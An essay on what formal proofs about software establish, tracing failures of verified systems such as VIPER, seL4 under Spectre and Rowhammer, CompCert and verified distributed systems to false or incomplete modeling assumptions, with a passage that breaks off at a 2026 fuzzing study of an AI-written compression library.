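# Verified software broken through false assumptions, and what it implies for guarantees about AI

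## What does a proof about a program establish?

Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable proof that a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. Engineers use it on software and hardware whose failure would be expensive or dangerous, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and processors. A proof covers every input in the model, whereas testing covers only some of a program's inputs. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948.

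Some programs with such proofs have failed anyway because the hardware, the specification or the surroundings did not match the proof's assumptions. Several proposals for making AI safe rely on the same general kind of proof. Whether these proposals would fail too depends on what a proof about a program establishes, which is narrower than the word "verified" suggests.

### A bounds-checked read

Take one line in the programming language C, a version of an example that Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, use:

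`if (i < LEN) { r = a[i]; }`

Here `a` is an array, a row of LEN memory cells numbered from 0. The line copies cell `i` into `r`. C lets a program read past the end of an array, where the memory may hold private data, so the programmer has added a check.

A specification is a formal statement of what a system should do or never do. For this line, it could be that the program never reads a cell outside the array. The proof also needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the machine and their surroundings. In a simple model, memory is a table with a value at each address, and each instruction is a rule for turning one table into the next.

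The proof covers the only two possible cases. If `i` is LEN or more, the check fails and the program reads nothing. If `i` is less than LEN, the program reads cell `i`, which lies inside the array because `i` is also at least 0.

The argument above did not show that `i` is at least 0. An ordinary C integer can be negative, and −1 is less than LEN, so it passes the check and the program reads the memory just before the array. A proof checker will not accept the second case until the author either gives `i` a type that excludes negative numbers or adds the assumption that no caller supplies a negative number. Much of the value of verification comes from catching mistakes like this.

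Other assumptions are less obvious: the array has LEN cells, nothing else changes `i` between the check and the read, the compiler translates the line faithfully, and the processor carries out the result as the model describes. Each of these is a modeling assumption, something the proof takes for granted about the real hardware, software, users or attackers. If A stands for all the assumptions together and P for the property, the theorem is "if A holds, P holds." Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about a British microprocessor in the 1980s, observed that the assumptions are explicit in the formal theorem, as the "if" part of an implication. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), Cohn warned that people lose sight of them in advertising and informal summaries.

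Some of the assumptions are that other components work correctly. The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for the proof to apply but that nobody has proved correct, here the compiler, the processor and the operating system. The verification boundary separates code that a machine-checked proof covers from code that people trust without one. If the array read has a proof and the function that calls it has none, the boundary runs between them. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (Computer Things, 2025) gives an everyday example from the Rust language. Rust's compiler can rule out memory errors in normal code if the passages marked "unsafe" contain none, and a human has to confirm that they don't.

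Verifying a large program also requires refinement, which is a proof that every behavior of a detailed system is allowed by a more abstract description of it. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) gives the example of a system that stores numbers and reports the largest. The abstract description keeps the whole set of numbers, while the program keeps only one, which starts at 0 and is replaced whenever a larger number arrives. The proof shows that the program's number always equals the maximum of the set, or 0 while the set is empty. This is true at the start and stays true after each new number arrives. The program therefore gives only answers that the abstract description permits, even though it doesn't store the whole set.

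The comparison covers only inputs and outputs. Two sorting programs that return the same lists count as equal even if one runs a thousand times slower. Engineers usually want this, but it leaves room for side channels, which leak information through physical effects such as timing rather than through a system's intended outputs.

### A model and the thing modeled

In a lecture on verification, Harrison (2008) described a chain of four items: the actual system, the design model, the formal specification and the actual requirements. A proof connects only the middle two. It doesn't show that the model matches the system or that the specification matches what people wanted. Cohn made the same observation about chips. A chip is an object that one can observe and measure, and the intention behind it is in the designer's head. Logic applies only to descriptions of the two, and no proof can certify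 that those descriptions are accurate.

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish two kinds of claim. A proof is a deductive claim about an abstraction, and it follows from axioms and rules. "This system is secure" is an inductive claim about the world, and it rests on observation. Useful arguments combine the two, but a proof alone never establishes that a real system is secure.

Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which an attacker accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. If someone does this to a verified system, the proof still holds for its model, in which a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but the attack shows that the model doesn't describe this computer. A proof about the array read has the same weakness. One could prove that the read touches only certain parts of the processor's cache, but the Spectre attack of 2018 showed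 that this is unsafe to assume about real processors.

A model can also be good enough for proving one property and useless for another. Murray and van Oorschot examine a proof by Khakpour and colleagues that programs on an ARM processor stay isolated from one another. ARM's manual leaves certain results "UNKNOWN", meaning they may vary from moment to moment and from chip to chip. The proof's model of the processor represents them all by one fixed value. Murray and van Oorschot think this mismatch is probably harmless for isolation. But the same model would almost certainly allow a proof that some instruction always returns the same unknown value, which nobody should believe of a real chip. A reader has to go carefully through about 7,000 lines of definitions to notice the mismatch.

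Specialists know that a proof holds only if its assumptions do, and they write "up to modeling assumptions" in their papers. Other people take "proved secure" to mean secure against everything. In February 2018 Google listed over 8,300 pages that mentioned seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free".

### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a system with a proof of "if A, then P" causes harm. If P held throughout, it was the wrong property to prove. If P failed, either the assumption A was false or the proof was invalid. These are the only three possibilities, and Computer Things divides them the same way.

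Machine-checked proofs can be invalid, though they seldom are. Proof tools usually have a command that makes the checker accept a statement provisionally, and authors can forget to go back and fill in the details. The checker may also have a bug that makes it unsound, meaning that it can accept a false claim. Rereading the proof doesn't help much, since Cohn's proofs about one level of the microprocessor ran to several million elementary steps. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* recommends running the proof through an independent checker instead. Even then, the theorem on the screen may not be the one people think they have, and the paper says there is no technical answer to that problem.

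Specifications go wrong more easily. A function called `inc` that subtracts one from its input is provably correct if the specification requires only that an integer go in and an integer come out. An extreme case is a vacuous specification, which is satisfied trivially and so doesn't constrain the behavior of interest. For example, "Whenever the alarm sounds, the doors lock" is true of any building where the alarm cannot sound. A specification that contradicts itself is even worse, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. Jaeger and Hardin wrote one that requires a number to equal both 0 and 1, and found that most tools for the B method, an industrial verification system, would report it as 100 percent proven. Trying to write the program would expose the problem, since no program can satisfy the specification, but some security certifications require a formal specification without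 requiring a formal implementation.

A proof can also rest on false assumptions. A well-known error in binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, got past informal proofs because they treated integers as unlimited in size. In many languages integers are limited, so the sum of two large positions in the list can overflow. One could equally call this a wrong property, and Computer Things concedes that the boundaries are fuzzy. Unlike the other two, assumptions can become false over time. A theorem that applied last year can stop applying when a vendor changes an interface or someone moves the program to a new processor. The program won't necessarily fail when an assumption is false, because people sometimes add an assumption only to make the proof easier, and the code may work without it.

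### The argument over program proofs

Critics doubted program proofs long before anyone had verified a large program. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it elsewhere and find the mistakes. They argued that nobody would do this for a proof about a program. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back the message "VERIFIED" with 20,000 lines of verification that no one will read. The work would also lose its value, because real specifications are enormous and change all the time (the payroll of the French national railroad needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and a verification might not survive the change of a single line.

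Two of their other points do not depend on any view of mathematics. First, the requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so some step from one to the other must be informal. Second, designers who trust a proof may remove their safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had already written that they made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected every program to be verified.

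In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader with ten years in statistical software agreed entirely and could not recall a single case in which a correctness proof would have been useful. The reader also distinguished mistakes in programs from mistakes in specifications, which a proof of the program would not fix.

The defenders' best answer to the social argument was that a proof does not need human readers. McCarthy (1985) wrote that being checkable by computer is part of what makes something a proof. He argued that programmers should debug proofs instead of programs, because a proof can eventually be made right, while no feasible number of successful test runs can show that a program is correct. The defenders have won on this point. De Millo and colleagues predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for any real-life program of sufficient size and complexity, but by 2018 Murray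 and van Oorschot could list verified kernels, distributed systems and implementations of the protocol that secures web traffic. A retrospective on the De Millo paper on Lipton's own blog, *A Polemical Overreach* (2019), ends with the question, "Did we miss the point years ago?" However, no advance in proof checking has removed the informal step, and I know of no reason to expect one could.

 

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a causal system, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

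In a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said it attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer answered that C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised something very similar when he wrote that pure deduction can reveal every consequence of running a program. The record is less clear than either side acknowledged. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that the circulating version of Hoare's sentence omitted the words "in any given environment", and that Hoare had elsewhere stated similar principles and then admitted that all the actual evidence was against them.

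Ladkin (2019) gives a much shorter reply in *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible, but only by using a vacuous specification, and Fetzer was worried about specifications that constrain what a machine does.

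The most useful contribution came from the logician Jon Barwise, who thought that both camps kept confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models (*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, 1989). Program verification is applied mathematics. Its theorems are certain about the model, but they tell us about the computer only as far as the model fits it, as with the mathematics engineers use for bridges. Fetzer was therefore right about the limits of verification but too gloomy about them, because models of computers are rather good compared with most models.

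### VIPER

A microprocessor called VIPER, on sale during this argument, provided a practical test of it. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a research station of the British Ministry of Defence, designed VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plant control. Its designers described it at four levels, from the effect of each instruction down to the logic gates, and meant to verify each level against the one above. Promotional material announced a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it".

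Cohn's machine-checked work on the VIPER microprocessor included only one completed proof, which related the top-level description to the next one down. That proof covered the order of events and treated the arithmetic unit as the same closed box in both descriptions. For the level below, Cohn worked out the effect of every instruction but never finished the comparison with the top level. The gate-level design had no formal proof. The designers had simulated more than 6,000 test patterns, but nobody had proved that these covered every case. Brock and Hunt (1991) reviewed the project for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* and found too little evidence for the claim that the gate-level design was proved. They also noted that the top-level specification omitted external resets and memory time-outs, which mattered for safety, so even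 a complete proof would not have covered them.

Cohn found errors in two of the descriptions, but the manufactured chips did not appear to share them, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. Cohn had also swapped two line names when turning a diagram into logic, and derived plausible results from the faulty version before noticing the mistake by chance. The critics objected to the word "proof" and did not report a defective chip.

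The affair also reached Parliament in June 1991, when the MP Tam Dalyell followed up a defence minister's May answer by asking about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability and its dealings with Charter Technologies, a company that had promoted the chip. Hansard (1991) records that the minister had nothing to add to the May answer. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie saw in the affair a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means (MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*), and later distinguished the logician's formal proof from the mathematician's rigorous argument (MacKenzie (1996), in *Proof and the computer*). That disagreement partly explains how heated the dispute was, but the gate-level claim looks weak on either conception because the tests' coverage was unproved. John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, remained confident in the chip because of careful argument,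 simulation and testing, but conceded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report that one cannot strictly claim a proof of any physical device.

Barwise also worried that a program can compute exactly what its designers specified and still be the wrong program for the place where people use it. Proving that a whole system does its job would require a model of its environment and its users, including their beliefs and desires. Barwise thought that modeling the computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. An AI system that acts among people has this kind of environment, and a guarantee about the system would still have the form "if A, then P". It is unclear whether anyone could write down an A that is true of the world and stays true, and a P that captures what people mean by safe.

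## How did Spectre get around isolation that had been proved?

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps programs apart. Since 2013 it has had a machine-checked proof that one program cannot learn another's secrets unless the configuration lets it. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that read secrets across such boundaries on most modern processors, and Spectre does not need a bug in the kernel. seL4's developers published their assumptions, so one can look up where the attack got in.

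### What the seL4 proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, against tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Some NIO electric cars run it.

The central theorem, from 2009, is functional correctness. The kernel's C code refines an abstract specification, so it does nothing the specification doesn't allow. Among other things, the kernel never crashes or reads outside an array. The first version took 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. Heiser counts 11 person-years, leaving out reusable frameworks, while the 2013 paper on confidentiality by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, *seL4*, gives about 25.

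The seL4 team compiles the kernel's C code with an ordinary, unverified compiler, then runs automatic tools that compare the compiled kernel with the meaning the proof gave to the C. This takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base. Klein, Andronick and colleagues point out in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the team's reading of the C standard doesn't have to be right either. If the compiler and the team's reading depart from the standard in the same way, the comparison succeeds and the theorem is still true of the binary.

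Functional correctness doesn't show that the specified behavior is secure, so the team also proved security properties of the specification, including integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can change only what its capabilities authorize. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, together with rights over it. Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, the property that what one party does or knows doesn't affect what another party can observe.

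For the confidentiality proof, Murray and colleagues divide the system into partitions and specify which partitions may send information to which. Suppose two states of the machine, s and t, agree on the scheduler's data and on the contents of every partition that may send information to a partition p over the next n steps. The theorem is that p's contents will be the same after n steps from either state. No other difference between s and t, including any secret that p has no right to, can therefore have reached p. The theorem does allow information about when other partitions ran to reach p, because the kernel runs them on a fixed timetable that everyone may know.

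The proof is 27,756 lines long and took 51 person-months. It covers all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel at the time, and it assumes that every program in every partition is malicious and that they all work together. All the seL4 proofs combined have since grown to well over a million lines.

There is also a gap at the upper end. According to *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026), nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification guarantees the behaviour that seL4's reference manual describes. For example, researchers who verified a library that runs on seL4 had to assume that one system call, which makes a program wait for a signal from another program, behaves as the manual describes. Sison reports that proofs for some such cases are almost complete.

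### What they assume, and where they hold

The seL4 project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of Arm assembly code, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware, which has to work as the formal model predicts. The model leaves out the caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so the proof assumes that the kernel manages them correctly. It also assumes that no device writes to memory without going through the processor, as many network and disk controllers can. For virtual memory, the mechanism that gives each program its own addresses, the developers proved a list of conditions, but the proof checker could not check whether the list was complete.

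The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model captures every relevant channel through which information could flow. The page continues, "We know this not to be the case."

The confidentiality theorem also applies only if the system is set up in a certain way. Every interrupt except the timer's must be off, so device drivers have to keep checking their devices instead of waiting for a signal. Communication channels between partitions must also stay in place once they exist. Murray and colleagues regard such limits as normal for high-security kernels.

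Which theorems a user gets depends on the processor. The table follows seL4's *Verified Configurations* and Heiser.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit RISC-V | proved | proved | proved |
| 64-bit Arm | proved | sources differ | expected by mid-2026 |
| 64-bit x86 | proved | not listed | not listed |

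For 64-bit Arm, the configurations page lists the integrity proof as in progress, but in March 2026 Heiser named only the confidentiality proof as missing. The first row also overstates how widely the 32-bit Arm proofs apply. Only one configuration, on one circuit board, has the full set, and the other verified 32-bit Arm configurations have only functional correctness proofs. All the proofs apply only to a single processor core. Heiser says a multicore proof is in progress and expects a proof of the version with stricter control of processor time in 2027.

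### Spectre, step by step

Recall the bounds-checked read from the previous section. Spectre needs a slightly longer line:

`if (i < LEN) { r = b[64 * a[i]]; }`

The program reads a byte from `a` and uses it to choose a place in a second array, `b`. A cache typically fetches memory in lines of 64 bytes, so each of the 256 possible values of the byte selects a different line of `b`. Suppose a password lies in memory somewhere after `a`, and an attacker can choose `i` but isn't allowed to read the password.

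The attacker first runs the code many times with valid values of `i`. Processors record how each check usually turns out, so this one now predicts that `i < LEN` is true. Next the attacker clears LEN and all of `b` from the cache and supplies a value of `i` for which `a[i]` would be the first byte of the password, which is 83 in this example.

To evaluate the check, the processor has to fetch LEN from main memory, which can take a few hundred cycles. Meanwhile, it carries on as if the check had passed, reads the byte 83, and fetches `b[5312]`, which brings line 83 of `b` into the cache. When LEN arrives, the check fails and the processor discards the results. `r` keeps its old value, but line 83 stays in the cache.

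The attacker now reads one byte from each of the 256 lines and times each read. The read from line 83 is fast and the other 255 are slow, so the secret byte is 83. The attacker then moves on to the next byte. An attacker with no access to `b` can instead fill the cache with other data beforehand and find out which part of that data the victim's fetch pushed out.

The instruction-set model describes what each instruction does to registers and memory. In that model, a failed check means no read happens. The model omits the speculative read of the password, the cache in which a line could remain, and the clock that times the 256 reads, and Spectre needs all three. Everything the model does include behaves as the proof predicts. Klein and colleagues confirm that seL4's model includes neither caches nor execution time.

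Leaks through the cache were well known before 2018. Those leaks required a program whose instructions accessed different memory depending on a secret, either because it was carelessly written or because it contained a Trojan signaling to an accomplice. Spectre can make a program leak even when its checks are correct.

### Did Spectre violate the theorem?

Spectre leaks data through timing channels, which the seL4 isolation proof published by Murray and colleagues in 2013, five years before Spectre, didn't cover. Their paper's threat model leaves timing channels to other techniques, and the paper states that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist in the current seL4 implementation". Slides for a talk that May by NICTA (2013), the Australian laboratory where they worked, put "doesn't cover timing channels" directly beneath the theorem. The 2013 paper therefore doesn't support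 the claim in *Guarantees in Software Security* (Böhme, 2024) that Spectre "violates the verified property".

The theorem excludes storage channels, in which one program leaves a value in a register or memory cell where another can read it. Böhme calls the property violated, but describes it the same way in the same sentence. A cache line is stored too, but the theorem defines a partition's contents by the formal model, which has no cache. Spectre therefore leaves the theorem true. It doesn't affect integrity or functional correctness either, because it changes no value in memory. seL4 had no confidentiality theorem on x86, though Arm lists the processor core on seL4's fully verified board among the designs that Spectre affects.

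Böhme's broader point is right. An attacker can break the security of a real system while every property of its model still holds. The abstract of the 2013 paper was also easy to misread. It lists the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code as assumed correct and adds, "We prove everything else." A processor vulnerable to Spectre can be correct according to its own manual, so someone who checked those assumptions could find that they all held and wrongly conclude that secrets were safe. The abstract later mentions channels that the proof doesn't cover, and the body of the paper discusses them frankly. Toby Murray, the lead author, later wrote with van Oorschot the paper that compares such assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy.

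Of the previous section's three possibilities, Spectre exploits a property that was too weak. One could equally say it exploits a false assumption, as in seL4's current list.

### How refinement can lose a secret

Murray and colleagues proved confidentiality for the abstract specification, which is much simpler than the C code, and then carried the result down by refinement. They estimate that this saved about a factor of ten in effort. For most properties the step is automatic, since every behavior of the code is a behavior of the specification. Confidentiality is an exception, and two lines are enough to show why:

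Specification: `output := 0 or 1`

Implementation: `output := secret`

The secret is a single bit. The specification allows an output of 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so someone who knows only the specification and sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret. The implementation's output reveals the secret every time, but the implementation is still a valid refinement because it always outputs 0 or 1, which the specification allows.

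Ordinary refinement looks at one run at a time, but confidentiality depends on comparing runs. Each run of the implementation is correct on its own, so the leak appears only when one compares runs and sees that the output changes with the secret. In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2007) changed the definition of refinement so that a step toward the implementation may never increase an adversary's access to hidden information.

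The seL4 team kept ordinary refinement and made the definition of security stricter. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, develops a definition in which every possible result from s must look the same to p as every possible result from t. Since s and t can be the same state, the two-line specification fails, because one run can output 0 and another 1. A specification passes only if it leaves open no choice that an observer could see. Code that refines such a specification must produce the one visible result it permits, so the code cannot add a secret to that result.

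Removing visible choices from seL4's specification took about 23 of the 51 person-months. In several places the kernel had been making choices that programs could see, based on data in its C memory that the specification didn't describe, and each of these was a possible leak. The work also exposed a channel that nobody had explicitly considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so deleting a capability can reveal whether another partition still holds one. To prevent this, the team required an extra copy of each shared capability in a place that no partition can reach. The work changed the C code only by adding a new scheduler and making one small simplification.

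The protection extends through the C to the machine code and stops at the hardware model. A processor implements a specification, the instruction-set manual, which leaves timing open. On real processors, timing depends partly on what is in the cache, which can depend on a secret, so the two-line problem recurs in the hardware. The strict definition doesn't help here, because it rejects only choices that appear in the model, and the model doesn't represent how long a read takes.

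The same gap can hide a storage channel. Murray and colleagues imagine moving seL4 to a processor with extra registers that the kernel never reads and, by mistake, never clears when it switches partitions. The proof might still go through, even though one partition could leave messages for another in those registers.

### Memory that changes by itself

Spectre only lets an attacker read memory, but Rowhammer changes memory without any program writing to it, so it also threatens integrity and functional correctness. Heiser writes that "all bets are off" if someone can make the hardware misbehave in this way.

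Yoongu Kim and colleagues described the fault in 2014, after finding bit flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. The next year, researchers at Google used it to take over a Linux machine by flipping bits in page tables, which determine what memory a program may use. seL4 also uses page tables, and it builds them in memory that user programs hand over, so a table may well sit physically close to a hostile program's data. A flipped bit in the right entry would give that program access to memory it was proved unable to reach.

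Manufacturers have since added defenses. In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published Phoenix, an attack on DDR5, the current generation of memory. It flipped bits in all 15 modules they tested, each made by SK Hynix, and gained full control of an ordinary desktop computer in under two minutes.

### Compilers that preserve results but not secrecy

Proofs about compilers have a similar limit. A verified compiler comes with a theorem that the compiled program behaves as the source program does, which usually means that it produces the same outputs. Suppose a programmer overwrites a cryptographic key with zeros after using it. Nothing reads those zeros later, so a compiler may remove the overwriting to save time. The outputs are the same, so the theorem still holds, but the key stays in memory. Böhme cites work by D'Silva and colleagues, who found that several standard optimizations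 can leak information or introduce side channels even when they provably preserve a program's meaning. The proofs cover the program's state but not that of the machine underneath.

Cryptographers are especially exposed to this because they try to write constant-time code, in which no branch or memory address depends on a secret. For example, to choose between two values according to a secret bit, they combine both arithmetically instead of writing an "if". A compiler may recognize what the arithmetic does and compile it to a branch on the secret bit.

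CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, originally had no theorem that constant-time programs stay constant-time when compiled. A program is constant-time if two runs that differ only in their secrets take the same branches and use the same memory addresses. In 2020 Gilles Barthe, Sandrine Blazy and colleagues proved such a theorem for a slightly modified version of CompCert. They first removed some possible sources of leakage from the compiler, then extended the formal meaning of each of its internal languages so that a run produces a record of its branches and addresses as well as its outputs. They could reuse much of CompCert's original proof, which suggests that the theorem had been missing because people hadn't chosen to specify the property, not because they couldn't prove it.

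The record lists only the branches and addresses from the program's intended run. It omits reads that the processor performs speculatively and then discards, so constant-time code can still leak through Spectre.

### Closing the timing channel

Researchers in Sydney developed a set of mechanisms, which they call time protection, to extend seL4's guarantee to timing. Ordinary memory protection gives two programs separate memory, but they still share caches and predictors, so the speed of one depends on what the other left there. Sison explains that the kernel must either divide each such piece of hidden processor state, so that each partition has its own share, or reset it at every switch from one partition to the next.

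The kernel can divide large caches between partitions, because the physical address of a piece of memory determines which part of the cache it uses, and the kernel can give each partition addresses that map to different parts. It can't divide the small caches and predictors inside a core this way, so it has to reset them. The reset may take longer if the previous program left more to clear, so the kernel also has to wait until a fixed time before it starts the next one. None of this protects a program that runs an attacker's code inside its own partition, as a web browser does with scripts, because the two still share the same caches and predictors.

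Qian Ge and colleagues tested time protection and found that it worked as far as the hardware allowed. The x86 and Arm processors they examined had no instruction for resetting many of the structures inside the core, and some had no way to switch those structures off, so some channels could not be closed. The researchers therefore asked for a new contract between hardware and software that requires processors to provide a way to divide or reset everything that affects timing. Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform developed with ETH Zurich, now does this. One instruction resets all the state inside the core and then waits until a set time, and the kernel can divide a large cache into parts of different sizes and clear them one by one.

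Proof and hardware design have influenced each other here. On older processors the kernel can try to clear a cache by loading other data into it, but Sison's group found that they could not verify this without knowing exactly how the cache decides what to evict. Manufacturers are unlikely to publish that, and a reset instruction is a much smaller request.

Another kind of contract describes what a processor may leak. In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed contracts that specify everything an attacker is allowed to learn from running each program. One contract might permit the attacker to learn the addresses a program uses in its normal run, while a weaker one might add the addresses the program touches after a mispredicted branch. A processor satisfies a contract if any two runs that look the same under the contract also look the same to someone watching the real cache. Programmers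 could then prove their code safe relative to the contract without modeling the whole chip.

Such a contract is still a modeling assumption, but people can test it. A tool called Revizor, published by Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues in 2022, generates short random programs, runs them on a real processor with different inputs, and looks for two inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract but leave different traces in the cache. On Intel processors it rediscovered Spectre and other known attacks without being programmed to look for them, and found new variants. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and ETH Zurich applied the method to the boundaries between programs, kernels and virtual machines. While investigating their report, AMD found a new group of leaks in its own processors. Tests like these can show that a processor violates a contract but can't prove that it satisfies one,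 because they cover only a sample of possible programs, much as ordinary testing covers only a sample of inputs.

New attacks have kept appearing. In May 2025 an ETH Zurich group showed that Intel's hardware defense against one form of Spectre had a timing flaw. The processor updates its branch predictor with a delay, so if a program switches into the kernel at the right moment, the processor records a prediction trained by the program as the kernel's own. Someone who had modeled the defense from Intel's documentation before then would have made a reasonable but false assumption. That September the same university published VMScape, an attack in which a rented virtual machine reads secrets from the software that hosts it, on AMD processors and some from Intel. StackWarp, published in January 2026 by researchers at the CISPA center in Germany, lets a malicious host shift a protected virtual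 machine's stack pointer, the register that shows where a program keeps its working data, on AMD processors. Like Rowhammer, it changes state that would be safe in a model.

The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. The team published a formal definition of the property in 2023. It first planned to have the specification record every address the kernel touches and to check that each belongs to the right partition. That would have broken the existing proofs in more than 685 further places, according to *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026), presented at a workshop in June. The team now plans to fix the permitted addresses in advance and prove that none of the kernel's references points outside them. That proof is in progress for the abstract specification, and the extension to the C code comes next.

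The extension is difficult because the C code touches addresses that don't appear in the specification. This was harmless under the old theorem, but it matters now because each such access can affect the cache and therefore another program's speed. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) examines how to show that a C program stays within a region of memory when the proof covers only a more abstract program with the same behavior. The current proof also covers only partitions that don't communicate. One-way communication needs a separate proof, because even when the receiver only reads a shared page, it can change the cache in a way that the sender could time. Even a finished proof would apply only to processors that satisfy the new contract.

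## Where do the bugs in verified programs turn up?

Spectre is one attack, so it can't show how verified software usually fails. To find that out, researchers have taken software with machine-checked proofs (a C compiler, three distributed systems, a compression library and some cryptographic libraries), looked for bugs in all its parts, and recorded which side of the verification boundary each bug was on. They have found dozens of bugs, almost all in code or descriptions that people had trusted without proof.

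### Random programs for CompCert

The first large search was part of a general test of C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The programs avoid everything the C standard leaves undefined, so each has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had compiled the program incorrectly. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

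One of these compilers was CompCert, the verified compiler from the previous section. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, give two conditions for its theorem: the compilation has to succeed, and the program must do nothing undefined when it runs. In 2011 the proof didn't cover the front end, which reads the C code and translates it into a simpler form. The first silent error that Csmith exposed was there:

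`int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared them as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs in the front end. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between number types.

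Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The instruction that reserves stack memory has only 16 bits for the size, and the model omitted this limit. For a program that needed a very large stack frame, CompCert could produce an instruction that was valid in the model but not on the real processor. The assembler, which turns assembly code into binary, rejected the instruction, so the failure was visible.

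Yang and colleagues then tested the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time and could not make it produce wrong code. Every other compiler they tested did produce wrong code, and they found optimizer bugs in all of those compilers but none in CompCert.

The front end was not the only part of CompCert outside the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé went through everything a CompCert user has to trust, which is called the trusted computing base. Most of CompCert is written in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and a tool translates the Coq code into the programming language OCaml. The trusted computing base therefore includes both the translator and the OCaml compiler. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no translator bug that could make CompCert miscompile a program, but they add that CompCert may be the only major project that uses the translator, so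 few other people would run into such a bug.

The translated code also calls handwritten OCaml functions. Coq assumes, as mathematics does, that a function called twice with the same argument returns the same result. OCaml doesn't enforce this, so a function can keep a counter and return a different number each time. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short example in which Coq proves that two calls to such a function return equal results, but the results differ when the program runs.

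CompCert's register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's fast registers, is one of these handwritten functions. The allocator produces an assignment and proved code checks it, so a bad assignment should at worst make compilation fail. This is an easy way to use complicated code without trusting it, but CompCert still assumes that the allocator behaves like a mathematical function. The allocator has a few global variables, and Monniaux and Boulmé think that two identical calls might return different results.

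### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers act together as one service, and each must cope when messages are lost or other computers crash. The protocols are hard to get right, which makes them good candidates for proof. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) read and tested the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. Some made servers crash, and others made them return wrong results to clients.

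Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the paper calls the shim layer, a thin layer of unproved code that connects the protocol to the network, the disk and the clients. Three were in specifications, two were in the tools that ran the verification, and none was in the proved protocol code. Chapar's shim layer, for example, sent messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver the same packet twice, but the proof assumed that a message arrives at most once. A duplicate could leave the copies of the data inconsistent.

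These assumptions concerned only a small part of what the systems trusted. The bugs were mostly at the interface between proved and unproved code, where one programmer has to supply exactly what another programmer's proof assumes. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test this interface, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. None of the bugs required an exotic fault in the processor or the operating system.

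### A compression library

In 2026, ten AI agents used the language Lean to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression library, and to prove theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt that April to break lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes.

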